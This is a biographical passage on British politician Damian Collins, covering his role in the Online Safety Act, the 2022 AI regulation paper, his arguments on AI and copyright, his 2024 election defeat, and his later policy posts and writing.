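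Liz Truss won that contest in September. She replaced the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, with Michelle Donelan and kept Collins in his job. The government planned to bring the bill back on 1 November. But Truss resigned, Sunak succeeded her on 25 October, and the bill was dropped from the timetable again. The new government wanted to give MPs time to consider further amendments, according to *Labour attacks ‘disgraceful’ delay as Online Safety Bill dropped from schedule* (Forrest, 2022).

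Labour's Alex Davies-Jones challenged Collins about the delay on 26 October. According to PoliticsHome's *Flagship Online Safety Bill Delayed For Second Time In Four Months*, he replied that he did not decide the Commons timetable and that the change of government might alter it. He said his department had worked tirelessly to get the bill ready. The delay was hard to defend because a coroner had found less than four weeks earlier that online material had contributed to Molly Russell's death.

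Collins left the government the next day. SBC News (2022), a gambling trade publication, called it a resignation. In his own statement, quoted in Racing Post's *Damian Collins steps down as gambling minister*, he gave no reason and said he would support the work "from the backbenches". Paul Scully replaced him. The white paper on gambling reform, another of Collins's responsibilities, was still unpublished. Collins had been the fifth minister in under two years to lead that review.

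### The 2022 paper on regulating AI

One policy came out while Collins was in office, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), published on 18 July 2022. Dorries signed the foreword, and Collins had been in the department for only ten days, so he can have had little to do with the contents, but he spoke for the policy as the responsible minister.

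The government proposed to regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. It planned no new law or AI regulator for the time being. Existing regulators, such as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority, would apply six principles in their own fields:

- AI should be safe.
- It should be technically secure and work as its designers intended.
- It should be suitably transparent and explainable.
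- Its use should take account of fairness.
- A person or company should be legally responsible for it.
- People should have a way to challenge its results.

Ministers declined to write a single legal definition of AI. They identified two features that made it hard to regulate: it learns from data in ways people may be unable to explain, and it can act without continuous human control. Regulators would work out their own, more detailed definitions and try guidance and voluntary measures first. The European Union was preparing a general AI law, and British ministers thought its fixed definition might hold back innovation.

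In the UK government's *UK sets out proposals for new AI rulebook*, Collins said that the rules had to "offer clarity to businesses, confidence to investors and boost public trust" and that a flexible approach would help Britain shape the future of AI. He had taken a very different position on social media, arguing for years that voluntary measures had failed and that companies needed a regulator with compulsory powers. The case for waiting was that AI was changing quickly and that medical systems and chatbots posed very different risks.

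The department admitted several of the plan's weaknesses, including that some regulators lacked the expertise or powers to apply the principles. It also recognised that deepfakes could damage public debate, and asked how the law should protect existing rights when companies trained language models on material from the web. The paper, published four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, left both problems for later.

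### From bill to Act

In late November 2022 Donelan removed the bill's duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. The largest services would instead have to remove what their own terms banned and leave up what those terms allowed. The bill kept the filtering tools for adults and the duties to protect children.

MPs had already completed the bill's committee stage, so the Commons took the unusual step of sending the affected clauses to a new committee. UK Parliament records Collins as a member from 7 to 15 December. He was by then a backbencher, but had been steering the bill as a minister seven weeks earlier. The committee approved the removal.

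Collins had said in July that the phrase "legal but harmful" had caused a lot of confusion. Dropping it made the bill easier to defend but only partly met Davis's objection, because companies still had to enforce whatever terms they published. The change also took the law further from what the joint committee had wanted on disinformation. When Abrahams raised the subject in July, Collins had pointed to the new offence of sending harmful false messages and to a planned offence covering disinformation by hostile states. Neither would cover most false claims, which people often share because they believe them.

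The bill became law on 26 October 2023, a day short of a year after Collins left office. Scully was the minister by then, and UKTN (2023) listed the Act among the measures he had supported.

### The Act in 2025 and 2026

The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those protecting children in July. Pornography sites and some social media platforms then began checking users' ages, which led to a public backlash. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act, many of them worried about privacy or censorship. Some campaigners for children thought the Act was too weak. Ian Russell had already told the prime minister in January that Britain was going backwards on online safety, and blamed Ofcom's cautious approach.

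The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee investigated misinformation after false claims about the murder of three girls in Southport helped set off riots in the summer of 2024. It concluded in July 2025 that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference even if fully in force, because it did so little about false but legal content. The committee also called for legislation to cover generative AI systems, which produce text, images or video.

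In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom could examine how X dealt with illegal images that users shared on the network, but the Online Safety Act did not then cover every chatbot. Parliament had designed the Act around search engines and material that users share with one another, so a chatbot fell outside it if it talked only to its user, did not search the web and could not produce pornography.

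## Work on technology and AI policy since October 2022

Collins spent his last 19 months in Parliament on the back benches, where he was free to criticise policies he had recently been responsible for. He soon did so over AI and copyright.

### Copyright and AI

In 2022 the Intellectual Property Office, the government body for patents and copyright, proposed a broad text and data mining exception, which would let AI developers copy works for computer analysis without the copyright owner's permission. Collins's brief as a minister had included the subject, though his department shared it with the business department.

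Collins criticised the proposal on 1 February 2023 in Westminster Hall, a second Commons debating chamber where MPs do not vote. According to Parallel Parliament, he said the government had chosen "the most extreme of the options considered" and seemed to have dismissed the concerns of rights holders. He said this had also surprised him when he was a minister, but he did not say whether he had tried to change it.

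Collins gave the example of a developer who analysed every Beatles song, produced new ones in the same style and kept the money. Sarah Olney, the MP who had opened the debate, thought new artists had more to lose. Collins agreed, saying that they would have to compete with imitations of famous musicians and that developers could spot a rising artist and quickly copy their style. He also compared the proposal to letting early radio stations play records for free because airplay helped sales.

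The Beatles example confuses imitating a style with the copying that developers do to train their systems, which is what the exception concerned. Copyright generally protects particular songs and recordings, not a style. Without an exception, musicians would have a better chance of charging developers for copying their work, but they still could not stop people from imitating them. The radio comparison works better because it is about paying to use actual recordings.

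Collins wanted "at least an opt-in or an opt-out" for creators. George Freeman, the science minister, confirmed that the government would not proceed with the proposal. Freeman and a fellow minister had already decided against it, so Collins's contribution was to get a clear answer on the record. Freeman still saw a problem to solve, because researchers in the life and social sciences had complained that they often could not find out whose permission they needed to use online material.

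The idea returned under the Labour government, which consulted on an exception that would let developers use works unless the owners opted out. Collins, who had left Parliament, criticised this plan in 2025 in *We can't give AI everything for free*, one of several articles he wrote for the pro-European magazine The New World. He supported Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer whose amendments to the Data Bill would have made developers reveal where their training data came from. Artists cannot tell whether a company has respected their opt-out if they do not know what it has copied. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, called for a "workable solution on transparency" but blocked the amendments.

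Collins's position had hardened since 2023, when he had been prepared to consider an opt-out. He now thought an opt-out was worthless without transparency. He also rejected the government's talk of balancing the interests of artists and AI companies, writing that "creators either have legal rights over their works or they don't". He wrote that nobody tried to strike a balance between tradesmen and the people selling their stolen tools at car boot sales. But he was assuming the point in dispute, because copyright law already contains exceptions and the consultation was about whether to add another.

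Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, defended the developers' position. He thought artists should be able to opt out, but said that expecting companies to ask before training "collides with the physics of the technology itself". Collins answered with a joke about Newton's third law and did not explain how a developer could get permission from so many copyright owners. Collins's argument for transparency is stronger, because the opt-out that Clegg supported depends on it.

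In July 2025, Donald Trump went further than Clegg, saying that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for "every single article, book, or anything else that you've read". In The New World's *Trump goes all in on AI*, Collins replied that publishing would end if writers did not get paid. That is a serious objection to Trump's policy, but Collins did not address the comparison between a person reading a book and a company copying millions of them.

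### Last work as an MP

Collins also supported the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, which had its second reading on 17 May 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 12 Paul Scully contributions*. The bill created a new competition regime for the most powerful technology companies, which the Competition and Markets Authority would enforce. Parallel Parliament's *1 Bob Stewart debates involving the Department for Business and Trade* quotes Collins calling it "a very important piece of legislation" and comparing the debate with those in other parliaments. The bill became law on 24 May 2024, six days before he stopped being an MP.

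MyData credits him with "a leading role" in passing both this law and the Online Safety Act. The claim is easier to support for the Online Safety Act. He also covered digital competition as a minister, but he had left the government by the time the competition bill reached the Commons.

In January 2024 he spoke in a debate on misinformation and online filter bubbles, in which people mostly see material that matches what they already like or believe. He has called for platforms to have a duty to remove deepfakes released maliciously during election campaigns, which is more specific than his committee's 2019 recommendation. He has also argued that the transparency rules for printed campaign material should apply online.

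The 2023 Birthday Honours list included an OBE, a British state honour, for Collins's work in politics and public life. His biography of David Lloyd George, prime minister from 1916 to 1922, came out the following year as *Rivals in the Storm*.

Collins lost Folkestone and Hythe to Labour's Tony Vaughan at the general election of 4 July 2024. The figures below, from the BBC's *Folkestone and Hythe results* (2024), measure changes against an estimate of the 2019 result on the constituency's new boundaries.

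| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Vaughan | Labour | 15,020 | 34.7% | +7.9 |
| Damian Collins | Conservative | 11,291 | 26.1% | −30.2 |
| Bill Wright | Reform UK | 10,685 | 24.7% | +24.7 |
| Marianne Brett | Green | 3,954 | 9.1% | +4.2 |

Vaughan's majority was 3,729, and the swing from the Conservatives to Labour was 19.1 percentage points. But Labour gained only about 3,000 votes on the 2019 estimate, while Collins lost almost 14,000. Reform UK, a right-wing party that did not stand there in 2019, took nearly a quarter of the vote and finished third, 606 votes behind Collins. The Conservatives lost 251 seats across the country, so the result probably had little to do with his record.

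### Posts outside Parliament

Collins had taken on the first of his outside posts while he was still an MP.

- 28 October 2022: director of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, according to Companies House's *Damian Noel Thomas Collins*. He joined the day after he left the government.
- Late 2024: non-executive director of Orbis Business Intelligence, a private intelligence firm in London co-founded by Christopher Steele.
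- December 2024: senior fellow at McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in Canada.
- From 1 September 2025: head of public policy at Geradin Partners, a law firm that specialises in competition and digital regulation.

He also directs the Fleet Street Festival of Words in London.

At McGill, Collins continues the international work he did as a committee chair. The centre asked him to compare how countries regulate large platforms while Canada was trying to write its own law, according to *Damian Collins, Former UK Conservative Minister, Joins our Centre* (2024). Collins told the centre that legislation was needed "to set minimum standards for online safety".

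The Center for Countering Digital Hate is a non-profit that publishes research on hate, misinformation and child safety on the large platforms. Its support for the Online Safety Act brought it into conflict with the US government in December 2025.

### Online safety and American pressure

Collins had been writing about this conflict since the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The British government had called the first such meeting, at Bletchley Park in 2023, a "safety" summit, but the French called theirs an "action" summit. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the audience that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and complained about the EU's online safety rules. Technology executives also argued that regulation got in the way of innovation.

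In The New World's *What happened at the AI summit in Paris?*, Collins replied that these rules came from public concern, not from meddling officials, because people had already seen social media spread threats, fraud, conspiracy theories and material promoting self-harm. His basic principle was that nobody should be able to use AI to break the law, whether on safety, competition or copyright. He saw some appeal in "tools not rules", the idea of giving companies free software to detect illegal material, but only if developers used it.

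This is a good answer to the claim that nobody outside government wants regulation. But Collins did not consider what regulation might cost, so it is a weaker answer to Vance, whose main worry was that rules would hold back American companies. Collins was also surprised that Britain had joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's non-binding declaration. He thought the refusal looked like an attempt to please Trump and feared that Britain would drift between the American and European positions.

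By April, Trump's tariffs had raised the possibility that Britain would weaken its digital laws in return for a trade deal. Collins argued against this in *Britain must not sell out Online Safety for tariff scraps*, published in The New World. He recalled that in 2020 the first Trump administration had asked for a trade agreement that would exempt American technology companies from British regulation, and that Liz Truss, then trade secretary, had refused.

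Collins called it a myth that digital regulation was an attack on free speech, arguing that these laws made platforms responsible for illegal activity. His main example was the April 2024 stabbing at a church in Wakeley, Sydney, which was filmed on the church's live stream. Julie Inman Grant, Australia's online safety regulator, ordered platforms to remove the footage. Google, TikTok and Meta complied, but X blocked it only in Australia and won a court case against having to remove it worldwide. A British court later heard that the Southport attacker had searched for videos of the Wakeley stabbing about 40 minutes before leaving home to carry out the murders.

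The Southport murders show why violent footage matters, but Collins did not address the difficult question in the Australian case, which was whether one country's regulator should decide what people in other countries can see. Britain could deal with such footage for British users through its own law, so the murders are a better argument for the Online Safety Act than for worldwide orders.

That December, the US imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including Imran Ahmed, the chief executive of Collins's organisation, the Center, who lives in the United States. One reason given was that the Center "supports the UK's Online Safety Act", according to The New World's *Trump’s free speech crusade only goes so far*. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused those on the list of helping foreign governments to censor Americans. The Independent reported that the administration had signalled it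 might target serving politicians or officials next.

Ahmed sued, alleging that the government was punishing him for his research and advocacy. A judge temporarily blocked his deportation the next day, JURIST reported in *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed*. Collins does not appear to have commented publicly on the case, even though he was a director of the Center and had been the minister responsible for the law.

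### Limits on giving up control

Collins set out his broadest view of AI in the July 2025 article on Trump's AI plan. He was responding partly to Chamath Palihapitiya, a technology investor and former Facebook executive, who had been discussing self-driving cars. Palihapitiya said people had a psychological need to feel part of the answer, but computers had made this unnecessary, so "you have to let go, give up control".

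Collins accepted part of this. He expected low costs and good results to persuade most people to trust self-driving cars and machines that read medical scans. But he wanted limits to protect citizens' access to the accurate information they need to make decisions in a democracy, and the ability of writers, artists and the media to earn a living. He doubted that human work would find an audience if AI systems chose what appeared in people's newsfeeds and bots produced much of the traffic that influenced those choices.

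Collins mostly uses "control" to mean the power to decide how these systems treat the public. He pointed out that societies had given responsibilities to publishers and broadcasters in print, radio and television while letting people choose what to read or watch. He did not want to leave such decisions to the companies that profit from AI. The principle is clear enough, but he did not say how to tell when an AI newsfeed has taken too much control or what the law should then require.

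In the same article, Collins wrote that governments should not require companies to act against legal speech, the position he had defended as a minister. But a rule limited to illegal content would do little to give citizens the accurate information he thinks they need.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained that "activist regulators" in the EU were imposing spurious fines and forcing companies to redesign their business models. Collins replied that regulators should step in if a business model involved promoting self-harm to children, fixing prices or using personal data without consent. He also criticised Meta for refusing to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice on AI.

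None of this work addresses catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems. Collins came closest in the Paris article, where he reported a warning by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, about an "Osama Bin Laden of AI" who would turn supposedly safe tools into weapons. Schmidt was describing deliberate misuse by people, and Collins cited him to show that leading figures in technology shared the public's concerns. Collins proposed no measures against that threat. His biographies list "AI safety" among his ministerial responsibilities, but when he writes about safety he usually means protecting people from abuse, fraud and harmful content online.

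### The question of commercial interest

Collins's job at Geradin Partners gives him a professional stake in these arguments. The Global Legal Post's *Geradin Partners makes double partner hire in Brussels* reported that he would help the firm's clients with the Online Safety Act, digital competition law, online copyright and AI. Collins wrote on LinkedIn that companies needed guidance on political and regulatory conditions that "can change quickly and in complex ways".

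The firm often acts against large technology companies. Chambers, a guide that ranks lawyers, lists the firm's work on a £13.6 billion claim accusing Google of abusing its dominant position. The claim is an opt-out class action, which covers everyone in the affected group unless they opt out. Chambers does not mention Collins in connection with the case. Tom Smith, a partner at the firm, represents news publishers, broadcasters and app developers on digital regulation, according to techUK's *Tom Smith*. News publishers in particular could gain if AI companies had to pay for the material they use.

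Collins was criticising Facebook in 2017 and the copyright exception in February 2023, and all four of the 2025 articles discussed here came out before he joined Geradin, the last about five weeks earlier. The job therefore does not explain how he came to hold his views, and it seems more likely that his record made him useful to the firm. Even so, he now argues for rules that could help the firm's clients, and readers of anything he has written since September 2025 should know that.

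Collins wrote a column for *The Mace*, a magazine about politics and public affairs, on 12 March 2026. According to the magazine's summary, he calls for more accountability from technology companies as AI "turbocharges social media". The summary also identifies him as the head of Geradin's public policy work. In an earlier column for the magazine, *Digital Confidential* (2021), he described the online world as "a personalised black box" working day and night to hold children's attention.

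The notes at the end of *The New World*'s articles on Paris and copyright describe Collins as a former technology minister but omit the Center for Countering Digital Hate, where he had been a director for more than two years.
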